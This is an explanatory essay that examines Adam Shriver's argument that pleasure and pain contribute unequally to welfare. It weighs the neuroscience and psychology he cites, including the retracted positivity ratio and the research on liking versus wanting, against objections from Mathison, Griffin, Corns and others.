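# Adam Shriver's argument that pleasure and pain contribute unequally to welfare

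## Shriver's claim and the three kinds of symmetry he rejects

In two 2014 papers, the philosopher Adam Shriver argued that pleasure and pain are different kinds of experience and do not count equally towards how well a life goes. He concluded that the moral demand to reduce suffering is more direct than the demand to increase pleasure, and that extra happiness alone can never justify an experiment that makes animals suffer.

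Shriver's argument is about welfare, or well-being, which means how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers have written much more about what makes a life go well than about what makes it go badly. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, suggests that they may have expected an account of the bad to follow trivially from an account of the good, with pain worsening a life in the same way that pleasure improves it, but in reverse. Shriver thinks that view is a mistake, and most of his evidence comes from neuroscience and psychology.

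He trained in those fields as well as in philosophy, with a doctorate from the Philosophy-Neuroscience-Psychology programme at Washington University in St. Louis. His dissertation, *The Asymmetry Thesis* (2012), already contains the central claim, that most ways of thinking of pleasure and pain as symmetrical are implausible given the scientific findings. Two papers followed. *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain to Animal Welfare* (2014), in the Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics, names three kinds of symmetry, argues against each, and works out the implications for research on animals. The companion paper on human well-being, in the Review of Philosophy and Psychology, deals less with ethics and more with motivation. In it, Shriver argues that there is no good evidence that a pain's unpleasantness can be separated from the drive to escape it, and he responds to the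 philosopher Jennifer Corns, who had argued that the two do separate.

Shriver later held research posts at Pennsylvania, British Columbia and Oxford. According to the Harkin Institute's *Meet Dr. Adam Shriver*, he joined the institute, a public policy centre at Drake University in Iowa, in 2021 and went on to direct its work on wellness and nutrition. He had left by the summer of 2026, when the institute appointed an interim director (Harkin Institute, 2026). That October, his author page on the Iowa politics website Bleeding Heartland listed him as host of Canary in a Cornfield, a podcast and newsletter (*Adam Shriver*, 2026).

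### Why utilitarians need an answer

Utilitarianism, in its most basic form, holds that right actions are those that maximise pleasure and minimise pain. Utilitarians have usually combined these two aims into one by adding up the pleasure an action would bring, subtracting the pain, and choosing the action with the largest remainder. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defined the greatest happiness as the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, where equal amounts of the two "annihilate each other for purposes of ethical calculation".

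People on both sides of the dispute over animal experiments reason this way. The utilitarian Peter Singer reasoned this way to argue against invasive research on animals that we would not be willing to carry out on humans. Defenders of the research reply that the animals suffer but the knowledge gained produces a greater benefit. If pleasure and pain offset each other on a single scale, then the slight pleasure of enough people would outweigh any finite amount of animal suffering. Both sides therefore need to ask whether pleasure and pain do offset each other in this way.

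Shriver was not the first to doubt that pleasure and pain are symmetrical. Karl Popper wrote in the 1940s that, morally, suffering and happiness "must not be treated as symmetrical", and the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld later defended a similar view at book length. Shriver adds an appeal to neuroscience. He opens the animal welfare paper by promising that neuroscience can supply "definitive evidence" on the matter, but he ends much more cautiously, conceding that the science is at an early stage and that later results could undermine his account.

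### The sensory and affective sides of pain

Pain has a sensory side and an affective side, but most people never notice the difference because the two nearly always occur together. The sensory side includes the pain's location, its type (such as burning or cutting) and how intense it feels. The affective side is its unpleasantness, or how much it bothers the person. Patients on morphine often report that they still feel their pain but don't mind it as much. Shriver explains this by saying that each side has its own pathway in the brain, and that the affective pathway has more of the receptors on which opiates act.

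Brain damage can produce a sharper version of the same split. Some patients with lesions in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain's inner surface, or in the fibres connected to it, have said that they still feel pain but that it no longer bothers them. Damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, can lead to pain asymbolia, in which people report pain but show no aversion to its cause.

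These cases affect what should count as the opposite of pleasure. If a morphine patient's pain has stopped bothering her, it is hard to see why it should still count against her welfare in the way that pain normally does. So Shriver frames his claims in terms of suffering, by which he means an experience that is unpleasant and that the subject wants to end. This definition excludes pain that the subject doesn't mind and can include experiences that are not pains. Heathwood (2022) mentions nausea, dizziness, fatigue and the itch one cannot scratch, all of which are typically unpleasant without being painful. The requirement that the subject wants the experience to end is the contentious part of the definition, and Shriver's strongest argument depends on it.

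### Three symmetries

Shriver named the three symmetries himself. They run from the strongest claim about how pleasure and pain match to the most abstract, and a person can reject one without having to reject the next.

Epicurean Symmetry is the view that pleasure is just the absence of pain, so decreasing one increases the other. Shriver takes it from the ancient Epicureans, who held that the greatest possible pleasure is the complete absence of pain. On this view, when a painkiller makes a toothache fade, the fading is itself a pleasure rather than the cause of one. Once nothing hurts, a slice of cake cannot add any more pleasure.

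Shriver rejects the claim that pleasure and pain are different states of the same brain areas. The claim has some support, since a review by the neuroscientists Siri Leknes and Irene Tracey lists sixteen regions that become active in imaging studies of pleasure and in imaging studies of pain. But Shriver replies that such images do not distinguish activity that excites other cells from activity that inhibits them, and do not show how much a region matters to the experience. He asks instead which regions are necessary or sufficient for each experience, and by that test the regions differ. The anterior cingulate and the insula are crucial for the unpleasantness of pain. For pleasure, the main candidates are "hedonic hotspots" such as the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, where stimulation strengthens pleasure reactions. Damage to the ventral pallidum can leave a person unable to feel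 pleasure at all.

This is decent evidence against a literal identity of brain states, but separate mechanisms can still have opposite effects on the same thing, as a boiler and an air conditioner do on a house's temperature. Shriver accepts this point and turns to a functional reading, on which pleasure and pain play directly opposed roles in our psychology, however the brain produces them. He challenges this reading with findings that bad events generally affect people more than good ones.

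An ordinary case is arguably stronger evidence than either body of research against the view that pleasure is only the absence of pain. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Woodard imagines Ash, who loves chocolate but one day gets no pleasure from eating it because something is wrong with his sense of taste. Woodard uses the case to separate the absence of a good from the presence of a bad. Ash has lost a pleasure without feeling any pain, which could not happen if pleasure were only the absence of pain. A committed Epicurean can reply that Ash already had all the pleasure possible because he was free of pain, but must then deny that chocolate ever made his day more pleasant.

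Somebody who drops the Epicurean view can still place pleasure and pain on one line, with a neutral zero in the middle. This is the picture Shriver draws from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, who wrote that pleasure and immunity from pain come to the same thing. Benthamic Symmetry is the claim that one unit of enjoyment raises well-being as much as one unit of suffering lowers it. If you spend an hour enjoying dinner with friends and the next hour with a headache exactly as strong as the enjoyment was, the evening has left you where you began. In symbols (which are not Shriver's), with E for the amount of enjoyment, S for the amount of suffering and W for their joint effect on welfare:

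W = E − S

Shriver rejects this because, in the studies he cites, negative feelings lower people's reports of their well-being more than comparable positive feelings raise them. Even if he is right, the two could count at different rates, as the philosopher James Griffin had already suggested. If it takes three units of pleasure to offset one of pain, we can write W = E − 3S. Shriver objects that this assumes a stable function relating the two, for which we would need evidence. Still, showing that suffering counts for more does not by itself show that it contributes to welfare in a different way.

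Shriver needs the last symmetry for that further claim. Sidgwick remarked that pain may be regarded as the negative quantity of pleasure, so that statements about pleasure apply, "by obvious changes of phrase, to pain". He was making a limited point about measurement, and Shriver acknowledges that in context the remark is virtually equivalent to Benthamic Symmetry. Shriver deliberately widens it, beyond what Sidgwick can fairly be held to, to capture an assumption he finds behind many discussions of well-being. In this wider sense, Sidgwickian Symmetry holds that whatever is true of how enjoyment relates to well-being is also true, in reverse, of how suffering relates to ill-being.

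Two friends enjoy a concert equally, but one had longed to go for months and the other came only because there was a spare ticket. One might well think the evening did more for the first, so perhaps what an enjoyment adds to a life depends partly on how much the person wanted it. Swapping enjoyment for suffering gives a parallel case, in which two people have equally unpleasant migraines and one desperately wants hers to stop while the other hardly cares. Shriver thinks this second case is not a real possibility for creatures like us, because he holds that suffering comes with a desire for it to end and that the desire grows with the unpleasantness. If he is right, a statement that may be true of enjoyment has no true counterpart for suffering.

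Taken literally, this definition would make the symmetry fail if Benthamic Symmetry did, because the statement about suffering that matches "one unit of enjoyment raises well-being by one" would be false. Shriver avoids this by allowing the units to be adjusted, so the definition has to concern the kind of relationship, not the rate of exchange. The claim covers every true statement about enjoyment and well-being, so a single exception refutes it. That makes it comparatively easy to reject, and rejecting it does little to show whether suffering matters more, or by how much.

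Philosophers doubted that pleasure and pain were symmetrical long before Shriver. G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that ethics would be simpler if pain were exactly as bad as pleasure is good, but that we have no reason to assume it is. Stone (2026), in *Pleasure and Pain*, finds an idea closer to Shriver's in the Victorian philosopher Julia Wedgwood, who held that we recoil from pain but have no equivalent orientation towards pleasure.

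### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that suffering matters more than happiness may have any of these in mind:

- The worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures.
- A pain is worse for the person who has it than an equally intense pleasure is good for that person.
- Suffering makes the world worse, from an impartial point of view, by more than the same amount of happiness makes it better.
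- We have a stronger duty to relieve suffering than to create happiness.

Mathison accepts the claim about intensity. He thinks that no pleasure comes near the pain of torture, and that pleasures level off in a way that pains do not. An hour's massage is nice but a much longer one stops being so, whereas more match burns hurt more. He presents this as an empirical fact about humans and admits that the intuition may only reflect the limits of our imagination. A defender of Benthamic Symmetry can agree with all of this, because if the worst pain is 100 and the best pleasure is 40, the pain outweighs the pleasure under W = E − S without any extra weighting.

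The claim about value to the subject depends on comparing pleasures and pains of the same size. Mathison's example is a stubbed toe at −10 and the enjoyment of a favourite rapper at +10. If the toe still makes you worse off by more than the music makes you better off, then pain has more weight for the person who feels it, as Mathison believes. The numbers must stand for intensity, because if they stood for value, the harm and the benefit would be equal by definition. Woodard is unsure that we can separate intensity from value.

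To get from there to the value of the world, Woodard recommends comparing outcomes rather than actions. Suppose Smith is the only inhabitant of each world. We can compare a world where he is at −10 with one where he is at −1, and a world where he is at 1 with one where he is at 10. We can then ask which gap is larger for Smith and, separately, which matters more impartially. The answers could differ. For example, someone might hold that both changes are equally good for Smith but that improvements matter more morally when the person is badly off to begin with.

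How strong our duties are is a separate issue from how much pleasure and pain are worth. Mayerfeld imagines a drug with no drawbacks that gives people a joy as intense as the pain that anaesthesia averts, and judges that providing it would be less important than providing anaesthesia. Many readers will agree. But a hospital might owe its patients pain relief and not entertainment even if an hour of each were worth the same. Woodard notes that Mayerfeld himself says stronger reasons to relieve suffering do not require any asymmetry in value.

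Shriver's evidence is mainly about how pleasure and suffering affect an individual's welfare, but his conclusion is about what we ought to do. Utilitarians can easily infer one from the other because they hold that the value of an outcome is the total of individual welfare and that the right action is the one with the best outcome. Anyone else needs a further premise. Even for utilitarians, this argument shows only that suffering has more weight than happiness, so enough happiness could still outweigh it.

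## Whether equal amounts of pleasure and pain cancel out

Most of Shriver's evidence against Epicurean and Benthamic Symmetry comes from studies in which bad things affected people more strongly than good things did. He also argues from anatomy that the brain areas crucial for pleasure differ from those crucial for pain's unpleasantness. He takes his list of pleasure hotspots, which includes the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem, from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues.

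To show that the mechanisms are separate, though, we would also need to know how damage to the pain areas affects pleasure, and how damage to the pleasure areas affects pain. Shriver reports that people with a damaged anterior cingulate stop minding pain, but doesn't say whether they still enjoy their food. The scans in which sixteen regions respond to both pleasure and pain don't settle the matter either, because separate groups of cells within a region might respond to each. A single group of cells whose activity rose with pleasure and fell with pain would be better evidence for a common scale.

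There is also a conceptual reason to doubt that pleasure is only the absence of pain. In *Pleasure and Its Contraries*, Olivier Massin (2014) argues that pleasure has two contraries, which he calls unpleasure and hedonic indifference. Someone waiting for a bus, for example, may feel neither good nor bad. If indifference is a real state, taking away a person's pain may bring them only as far as indifference.

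Against the functional reading of Epicurean Symmetry, on which pleasure and pain play opposite roles, Shriver cites a 2001 review by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who concluded that bad is stronger than good across a wide range of psychology. Among their findings:

- Negative interactions between partners predict the success of a marriage far better than positive ones do.
- Bad environments have a powerful effect on children's development, and good environments have only a very small one.
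- People spend more time thinking about bad events in their lives than about good ones.
- Pessimism predicts health better than optimism does.

The review covers much more than pleasure and pain, as Shriver acknowledges. Two things can also have opposite roles without being equally strong. Braking is the opposite of accelerating, for example, even though a car's brakes can slow it faster than its engine can speed it up.

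Shriver also looks for effects that only bad experiences have. In a 2004 experiment, Jari Hietanen and Kalevi Korpela showed people pleasant, neutral or unpleasant scenes, followed by photographs of faces whose emotion they had to identify. At 200 milliseconds, the unpleasant scenes made people quicker to recognise angry faces and the pleasant scenes had no similar effect, but at 1,000 milliseconds both kinds of scene had an effect. The experiment therefore found a timing difference of less than a second, which is interesting for the study of vigilance but is weak evidence about whether pleasure is the absence of pain.

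### Bad events and bad feelings

Shriver's most direct evidence against Benthamic Symmetry is a diary study by the psychologist Randy Larsen. For 56 days, people recorded their positive and negative feelings along with what happened to them. Independent raters then judged how good or bad each event would be for the average person. On days when the good and bad events were about evenly matched, people reported significantly more negative than positive feeling. Shriver concludes that negative affect has more influence on how people rate their well-being.

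But the study seems to show instead that bad events cause more bad feeling than comparable good events cause good feeling. Suppose you get a parking fine and an unexpected refund of the same amount on the same day, and the fine causes 3 units of suffering while the refund causes 1 unit of enjoyment. Your day has gone badly, at 1 − 3 = −2, even though each unit of suffering counts as much as each unit of enjoyment. If we responded to the study by tripling the weight of suffering, we would get 1 − 9 = −8 and count the same asymmetry twice.

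The same problem affects a remark Shriver quotes from Larsen and Zvjezdana Prizmic, that the negative system produces a larger response "per unit input" than the positive one. The input is what happens to a person, and the response is how they feel about it. To test Benthamic Symmetry, one would have to compare equal amounts of pleasure and suffering and see whether the suffering still affected the person's well-being more.

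Shriver also cites ratios from John Gottman's research on marriage, which found that couples who stay together and are satisfied have about five positive exchanges for every negative one. The cutoff was 5.1 to 1 for what the partners said and 4.7 to 1 for the emotions they expressed. These ratios don't show that one bad exchange cancels out five good ones, because a couple might separate while their marriage is still doing both of them some good, if each expects to be happier alone or with somebody else.

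Ratios of this kind also count episodes without accounting for their intensity. Shriver notes in a footnote that most people's normal state is mildly pleasant, and that many people have far more mildly pleasant experiences than negative ones. If a typical pleasant moment has an intensity of 1 and a typical unpleasant moment has an intensity of 3, three pleasant moments balance one unpleasant moment without any extra weight on suffering.

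### What happened to the positivity ratio

The most famous of these ratios comes from a 2005 paper by the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada. They counted college students as flourishing if they functioned well in at least six of eleven areas, such as purpose in life and relations with others. In two sets of data, the flourishing students had 3.2 and 3.4 positive emotions for each negative one, and the other students had 2.3 and 2.1. Fredrickson and Losada also claimed, based on a mathematical model, that people with a ratio between 2.9013 and 11.6346 would flourish and everybody else would languish.

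Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, showed that the threshold had no basis. Losada had observed 60 business teams in meetings and described their changing emotions with the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of fluid convection published in 1963. Equations like these are valid only for quantities that change smoothly and without randomness, and whose rate of change depends only on their present values. Brown and colleagues found that Losada had given almost no reason to think that emotions meet these conditions.

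The exact number was also an artefact of the constants in the equations. In the Lorenz model, steady convection becomes unstable once a quantity r, which roughly measures the tendency towards convection, exceeds a critical value:

r_crit = σ(σ + b + 3) / (σ − b − 1)

Lorenz used σ = 10 and b = 8/3, which give a critical value of about 24.7. He took those numbers from an earlier researcher who had chosen them as an illustration. If b were 3, the critical value would be about 26.7. Losada used Lorenz's constants without giving any reason to think they fitted human emotions, and other constants would have produced a different positivity ratio.

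*American Psychologist*, which had published the 2005 paper, withdrew the modelling and both critical ratios in 2013. Fredrickson accepted that the mathematics was questionable but maintained that there was solid evidence for the benefits of a high ratio. Her critics Brown, Sokal and Friedman replied in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking* (2014) that there was no evidence for any tipping point. In a further reply, *Positive psychology and romantic scientism* (2014), they wrote that even the Finnish researchers who defended some of the mathematics conceded that nothing justified applying these equations to emotions.

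Shriver's draft relies on the 2.9 figure and does not mention the dispute. Its reference list contains nothing later than 2010, so he probably wrote the passage before the critique appeared.

The students' averages don't depend on the Lorenz equations, and Brown and colleagues did not object to the general idea of comparing positive with negative emotions. But the averages are what we would expect if Benthamic Symmetry were true. Suppose one student has 32 pleasant moments and 10 unpleasant ones, and another has 23 pleasant and 10 unpleasant. If every moment counts equally, the first student's total is +22 and the second's is +13, so we would expect the first to be doing better. To find out how much pleasure offsets a given pain, we would have to look at people whose lives are neither good nor bad for them overall, and nobody showed that the students who fell short of flourishing were such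 people.

Several of the other outcomes Shriver cites do not measure welfare. Losada's business teams counted as successful if they were profitable, satisfied their customers and impressed outside evaluators, which a team can do while its members are miserable. People's own reports of their well-being are more relevant, but they could also mislead, because people who spend more time thinking about bad events may give them too much weight when asked how their life is going. However, brooding is itself unpleasant, so part of the effect may be real.

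There is still good evidence that bad events tend to affect us more than good ones. This matters a great deal in practice, but it is consistent with Benthamic Symmetry.

### Changing the units

Even if the studies did show that suffering has more weight, James Griffin's suggestion that pleasure and pain count at different rates might preserve the symmetry between them. Shriver considers a second version of this suggestion, in which we measured pleasure wrongly and what we called three units of it was really one.

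Shriver answers both by demanding evidence of a function relating pleasure and pain. Without it, he thinks we should accept a revised symmetry only if we already have good intuitive reasons to believe that the two contribute to well-being in similar ways.

Shriver fairly asks Griffin for a function that converts between pleasure and pain, but a page earlier he cites one that would serve, Larsen and Prizmic's estimate that bad is stronger than good by a factor of 3.14. Griffin can use this estimate if it is sound, and if it is too rough for that, it is also weak evidence that a unit of suffering counts for more than a unit of pleasure. The ratios range from 2.9 to about 5, which does suggest that there is no single rate, but they come from measurements of very different things.

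The proposal that we measured pleasure wrongly makes the symmetry true by definition if we call a pleasure and a pain equal only when they cancel out. Mathison therefore argues that we need a way to compare intensities without first deciding how good or bad the experiences are. He thinks we have at least a rough one, since we understand the claim that torture is more intense than the pleasure of eating a jelly bean. Following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, he also suggests that pleasures and pains of similar intensity take up similar amounts of our attention.

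### Mathison's test

Pleasures and pains are hardest to match in intensity at the extremes. Mathison points out that if no pleasure is as intense as the worst pains, some popular arguments for giving pain more weight are weaker. On a scale from −10 for the worst pain imaginable to +10 for the best pleasure imaginable, −10 and +10 will probably not be equally intense. When people say they would not accept an hour of agony in return for an hour of bliss, they may simply be imagining an agony more intense than the bliss.

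Mathison considers pain and pleasure separately. For pain, he borrows Jamie Mayerfeld's comparison between twelve hours of severe torture and a lifetime that is bleak and lonely but bearable. Mayerfeld judges that the torture would involve the worse suffering despite being much shorter, which suggests that the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity. For pleasure, Mathison asks whether twelve hours of euphoria would be better than a lifetime of mild pleasures such as back rubs and decent meals. He thinks not, and concludes that the value of pleasure does not grow faster than its intensity.

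If Shriver is right, no fixed ratio of pleasure to pain will make them cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pleasure's value equals its intensity and a pain's badness equals the square of its intensity divided by 10. A pain of intensity 20 then has a badness of 40, so it takes two pleasures of intensity 20 to offset it. A pain of intensity 40 takes four pleasures of intensity 40. Griffin could still accept a ratio that varies with intensity, since that is also a function.

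Mathison concludes that pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good, but his test compares pains only with pains and pleasures only with pleasures. It can therefore show that the two curves have different shapes, but not which is higher at a given intensity. With the same numbers, a pain of intensity 5 would have a badness of only 2.5, which is less than the value of a pleasure of intensity 5. The test also depends on our judgements about twelve hours of torture, which he admits most people cannot imagine.

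Another of Shriver's cases, adapted from Derek Parfit, does compare pleasure with pain directly. Parfit imagined waking up in hospital unable to remember whether you have already had a very painful operation or are still waiting for it. You would be desperate to learn that it was over. If the procedure instead caused an equally intense pleasure that you would forget afterwards, you would prefer to have it still to come, but you would be only mildly disappointed to learn that it was over. We can avoid the problem with extremes by starting with a pleasure we can imagine and matching the pain to it.

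### Symmetry as the default

But evolution may explain our dread of the operation. An animal that fails to escape a predator loses all future chances to reproduce, whereas one that misses a chance to mate will often get another. Natural selection could therefore have made us keener to avoid pain than to gain pleasure, even if a unit of pain doesn't matter more than a unit of pleasure. The philosopher Travis Timmerman thinks there is a good argument of this kind for discounting our stronger aversion to pain, though he is unsure how much it proves.

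Timmerman also thinks we should presume symmetry unless we have a specific reason not to, because asymmetries in value look ad hoc. Symmetry here means that every basic feature that makes a life good has a counterpart that makes a life bad. The counterpart of knowledge, for example, might be unjustified false belief. He treats it as a separate, largely empirical question whether the best state a creature can reach is as good as its worst state is bad, and he would not be surprised if it weren't.

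Neither of these is quite Benthamic Symmetry. Pleasure and pain could be perfect counterparts in Timmerman's sense even if one counted three times as much as the other toward welfare. Bob Fischer, who worked with Shriver on comparing the welfare of different species, also assumes symmetry by default, but between the intensity of the best pleasures and that of the worst pains. He is open to the possibility that pleasures and pains of the same intensity affect welfare differently. So the presumption of symmetry may put the burden of proof on Shriver without giving him much to rebut.

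Shriver also appeals to evolution, but to support his view. He finds it plausible that negative reactions play a special role in our psychology because they protected our ancestors from threats to their lives. Whether this history supports his view depends on what natural selection changed. If it made pains more intense, we really do suffer more, and the evolutionary cause doesn't make that suffering less real. But if it made us judge pains to be worse than they are, we have a reason to distrust the judgements Mathison relies on.

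Magnus Vinding replies to the evolutionary argument in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. He largely accepts that avoiding the worst outcomes mattered more to our ancestors than achieving the best ones. But he points out that even if the best possible pleasure were as intense as the worst possible pain, they wouldn't necessarily be equal in value. He also argues that we have biases in the other direction. Our powerful drive to go on existing may incline us to believe that pleasure can make up for suffering, and we are so used to positive and negative numbers that we may apply them to experiences without asking whether they fit.

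These are reasonable grounds for thinking that evolution doesn't establish symmetry. Vinding's positive case is more controversial. He finds it plausible that no experience can be better than a completely undisturbed state of mind, which is close to the Epicurean view. Anyone who thinks chocolate used to make Ash's day better, rather than merely removing some disturbance, will want a further argument.

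### Pain as a distraction

In *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being*, Daniel Pallies (2025) accepts that pain counts for more than an equal quantity of pleasure and tries to explain why. In his view, pains and some pleasures are partly self-defeating because they motivate us to pursue certain ends while distracting us from pursuing them. A bad toothache, for example, gives you an urgent reason to find a dentist but makes it hard to concentrate on finding one. Pallies argues that this is almost unavoidable in any system whose function is to alert us to problems and direct us towards solutions.

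The explanation fits the evolutionary story, since an alarm that is easy to ignore would not be much use. But it makes the extra badness of pain instrumental, meaning that it comes from pain's short-term effects on us and not from how pain feels. By contrast, *Pain's Evils*, by the philosopher Adam Swenson, treats the way pain undermines our self-control as a second respect in which pain is bad in itself.

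The difference matters for Benthamic Symmetry because, if Pallies is right, an hour of toothache could be exactly as bad in itself as an hour of equally intense enjoyment is good, and still leave you worse off overall because you got nothing done. A utilitarian who adds up all the pleasures and pains that follow from an action already counts any later suffering that the distraction causes, so giving the toothache extra weight would count that suffering twice.

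## Whether suffering is tied to desire in a way that pleasure is not

Even if pleasure and suffering count at different rates, they could still affect well-being in the same way, so Griffin's proposal leaves Sidgwickian Symmetry standing. To reject it, Shriver needs a difference that no change of units could remove. He thinks he finds one in how pleasure and suffering relate to desire. His argument has four steps:

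1. Anyone who is suffering has some desire for the suffering to end.
2. People can enjoy something without any desire for the enjoyment to continue.
3. So suffering has a connection to desire that enjoyment lacks.
4. So we cannot assume that suffering and enjoyment contribute to well-being in the same way.

The desire to end the suffering doesn't have to be the sufferer's strongest desire. Shriver's example is a captive who wants the suffering to stop but has a stronger desire not to tell terrorists where the other troops are. He also limits the claim to creatures with our psychology, so an imaginary being that suffered without wanting relief would not refute it.

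The last step assumes that people's desires affect how good or bad an experience is for them, a premise Shriver doesn't defend. Someone who thinks only the feeling counts can accept everything he says about desire and still believe in Sidgwickian Symmetry. On that view, the friend who came to the concert because there was a spare ticket gained just as much as the friend who had longed to go, provided they enjoyed it equally. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already think desires matter to welfare.

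### Liking and wanting

Shriver's evidence about pleasure draws on the work of Kent Berridge, who separates "liking" a reward, the pleasure reaction to it, from "wanting" it, the motivation to get it. With rats, researchers can judge liking from the faces the animals make when they taste sugar, and wanting from how hard they work to obtain it. Shriver describes five findings, and credits much of his discussion of them to the philosopher Tim Schroeder:

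- Lamb and colleagues (1991) offered former addicts a choice between saline and a solution with a small amount of morphine. They preferred the morphine, although they reported no additional pleasure from it.
- Fischman and Foltin (1992), in research on cocaine, found that people would work for solutions containing drugs while reporting no pleasure from them.
- Berridge and Robinson (1998) described rats with damage to the brain's motivational system. The rats still made pleasure faces when given sugar solution but were no longer motivated to consume it.
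- Wyvell and Berridge (2000) gave rats amphetamine, which made them press a lever frantically for sugar pellets. Tests indicated that the rats liked the pellets no more than before.
- In another experiment, stimulating the motivational system made rats eat large amounts of food eagerly while their faces indicated that they disliked the taste.

Most of these findings are cases of wanting without pleasure, or of more wanting without more pleasure. They don't show that there can be pleasure without wanting, which is Shriver's premise. Only the rats with damaged motivational systems support it directly. The other findings support it indirectly, because they suggest that the brain produces liking and wanting by separate mechanisms, and one such mechanism can often fail while the other still works.

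Even the result with the damaged rats leaves some room for doubt. Berridge has written about the possibility of unconscious liking, so a rat's face might not show what the rat feels. A rat that makes no effort to get sugar may also want the taste already in its mouth to last, just as you may want to savour the last chocolate in a box without wanting another. Some philosophers explain pleasure itself in terms of desire, including Heathwood (2006) in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*. On a common version of that view, an experience is pleasant if you want it, for its own sake, to continue, so a lack of interest in getting more would not refute the view.

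Better evidence comes from people, who can say how much they enjoy a drug and how much they want it. Michael St. Jules cites two studies that asked them, Brauer and de Wit (1997) and Leyton and colleagues (2007), in *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites*. Suppressing the dopamine system lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted a drug but not their ratings of how pleasurable it was. This suggests that the strength of a desire can change while the pleasure stays the same, which is much of what Shriver needs. It doesn't prove that anybody enjoyed a drug without wanting it at all, since people who wanted it less may still have wanted it somewhat.

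The rats that ate food they disliked are a problem for Shriver, though. If a rat's face is good evidence of pleasure, it should also be good evidence of displeasure, and these rats were pursuing something unpleasant when, on his view, they should have been avoiding it. Shriver could reply that they did want the taste to stop, but that the stimulation created a stronger drive to eat, just as the captive's loyalty is stronger than the desire for relief. That may be right, but his description of the experiment gives no evidence that the rats wanted the taste to stop.

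### Losing unpleasantness and avoidance together

Shriver admits that researchers have had less success finding the brain's "punishment" centres than its reward centres. He thinks the best candidates are the areas that make pain unpleasant, the anterior cingulate and the insula, because interfering with them seems to remove both the unpleasantness of pain and the desire to avoid it.

Part of Shriver's evidence comes from patients whose pain stopped bothering them after cingulate damage, including some who had a cingulotomy, an operation for severe chronic pain. People with pain asymbolia seem to lose the urge to escape as well. Bain and Brady (2014) note in *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure* that these patients don't grimace or pull away when pricked with a pin, and that some even smile.

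The animal experiments had similar results. Johansen and Fields (2004) injected an excitatory chemical into the anterior cingulate of rats, and the rats began to avoid places where nothing painful had happened. After an inhibitory injection, rats failed to avoid places where they did receive painful stimulation. Dong and colleagues (1996) damaged an area of monkeys' brains strongly connected to the insula. The monkeys could still identify a painful stimulus but no longer tried to avoid it.

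Shriver concludes that suffering "cannot be pulled apart from desire in the way that pleasure can", but this doesn't follow from the fact that unpleasantness and avoidance disappeared together. A single cause can remove two things even if they are separable. For example, a power cut turns off both the lights and the fridge, but the fridge can also break down while the lights are on.

A further difficulty with the animal studies is that they used avoidance as the main sign of unpleasantness. When a rat stops avoiding the place where it gets hurt, the pain may have stopped bothering it, or the pain may be as unpleasant as ever and the rat may have lost the motivation to do anything about it. The rat would behave the same way in both cases, so these experiments could not have revealed unpleasantness without avoidance. Research on pleasure had the advantage of two measures, the rat's facial expressions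 and its effort, and the two could give different results.

Patients' descriptions of their pain aren't always precise enough. "It doesn't bother me" could mean that the pain is no longer unpleasant, or that it is still unpleasant but the patient no longer wants to be rid of it. A doctor would have to ask about the unpleasantness and the desire separately.

The clinical evidence is also weaker than Shriver's summary suggests. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, point out that most of the early cingulotomy studies had poor controls. In a later study, most patients reported only mild improvement after a year and still had significant pain. Only two studies had tested a patient's response to painful heat or cold after the operation, and in both the patient rated the pain as more unpleasant.

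Pain asymbolia is very rare. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about thirty since Schilder and Stengel described the first in 1928. The evidence linking it to the insula comes largely from six stroke patients whom Berthier and colleagues described in 1988. According to Feinstein and colleagues, the damage often extended beyond the insula, and nobody had replicated the finding. Shriver has since acknowledged in an online discussion that the asymbolia cases are "a bit strange in other ways" and that some researchers doubt whether cingulotomy separates the feeling of pain from its unpleasantness.

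Shriver also makes the stronger claim that the desire to escape a pain grows with its unpleasantness. None of the evidence in his paper tests this. A test would need to vary how unpleasant a pain is and separately measure how much the person wants it to stop.

### Corns's objection

Jennifer Corns thinks that unpleasantness and motivation can each occur without the other. In *Unpleasantness, Motivational Oomph, and Painfulness* (2014), she uses everyday cases and neurobiological and behavioural evidence to argue for this double dissociation. Shriver can accept that motivation occurs without unpleasantness, since he never says that we avoid things only when we are suffering. But he has to resist the claim that an experience can be unpleasant without motivating us to end it.

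This claim could be about the brain or about experience. Different brain processes might produce a pain's unpleasantness and the urge to escape it, even if we always feel the two together. Similarly, the brain might process a ball's colour and shape separately, but nobody sees a patch of colour with no extent. Bain and Brady report that Corns's main conclusion is about processing, though she thinks the separation probably occurs in experience too.

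Shriver replies in his companion paper that there is no compelling evidence of such a separation. He accepts that someone can find an experience pleasant without feeling even slightly inclined to have more of it. But he denies that anyone can find an experience unpleasant without being at least somewhat motivated to end it or remove its cause.

If Corns had shown only that the brain processes unpleasantness and motivation separately, Shriver could reasonably ask for evidence about experience. But he would have to apply the same standard to pleasure. A rat's facial reaction to sugar is also primarily evidence about its brain and body, and Bain and Brady warn that Berridge's data need careful interpretation because of how he defines "liking" and "wanting". The human drug studies meet the standard better, but neither side seems to cite a comparable study of pain, in which people rated a pain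 as equally unpleasant but had less desire to be rid of it.

Some ordinary experiences look like counterexamples to Shriver. People enjoy painfully spicy curries, and the burning seems to be part of what they enjoy, unlike the pain that people with sensitive teeth put up with to eat ice cream. If the burning is unpleasant and they don't want it to stop, then unpleasantness doesn't always bring a desire for it to stop. Shriver could reply that the burning isn't really unpleasant in this setting, or that part of the diner does want it to stop (many do reach for water). Both replies are plausible for some diners, but he would need a way to check which is true without assuming his conclusion.

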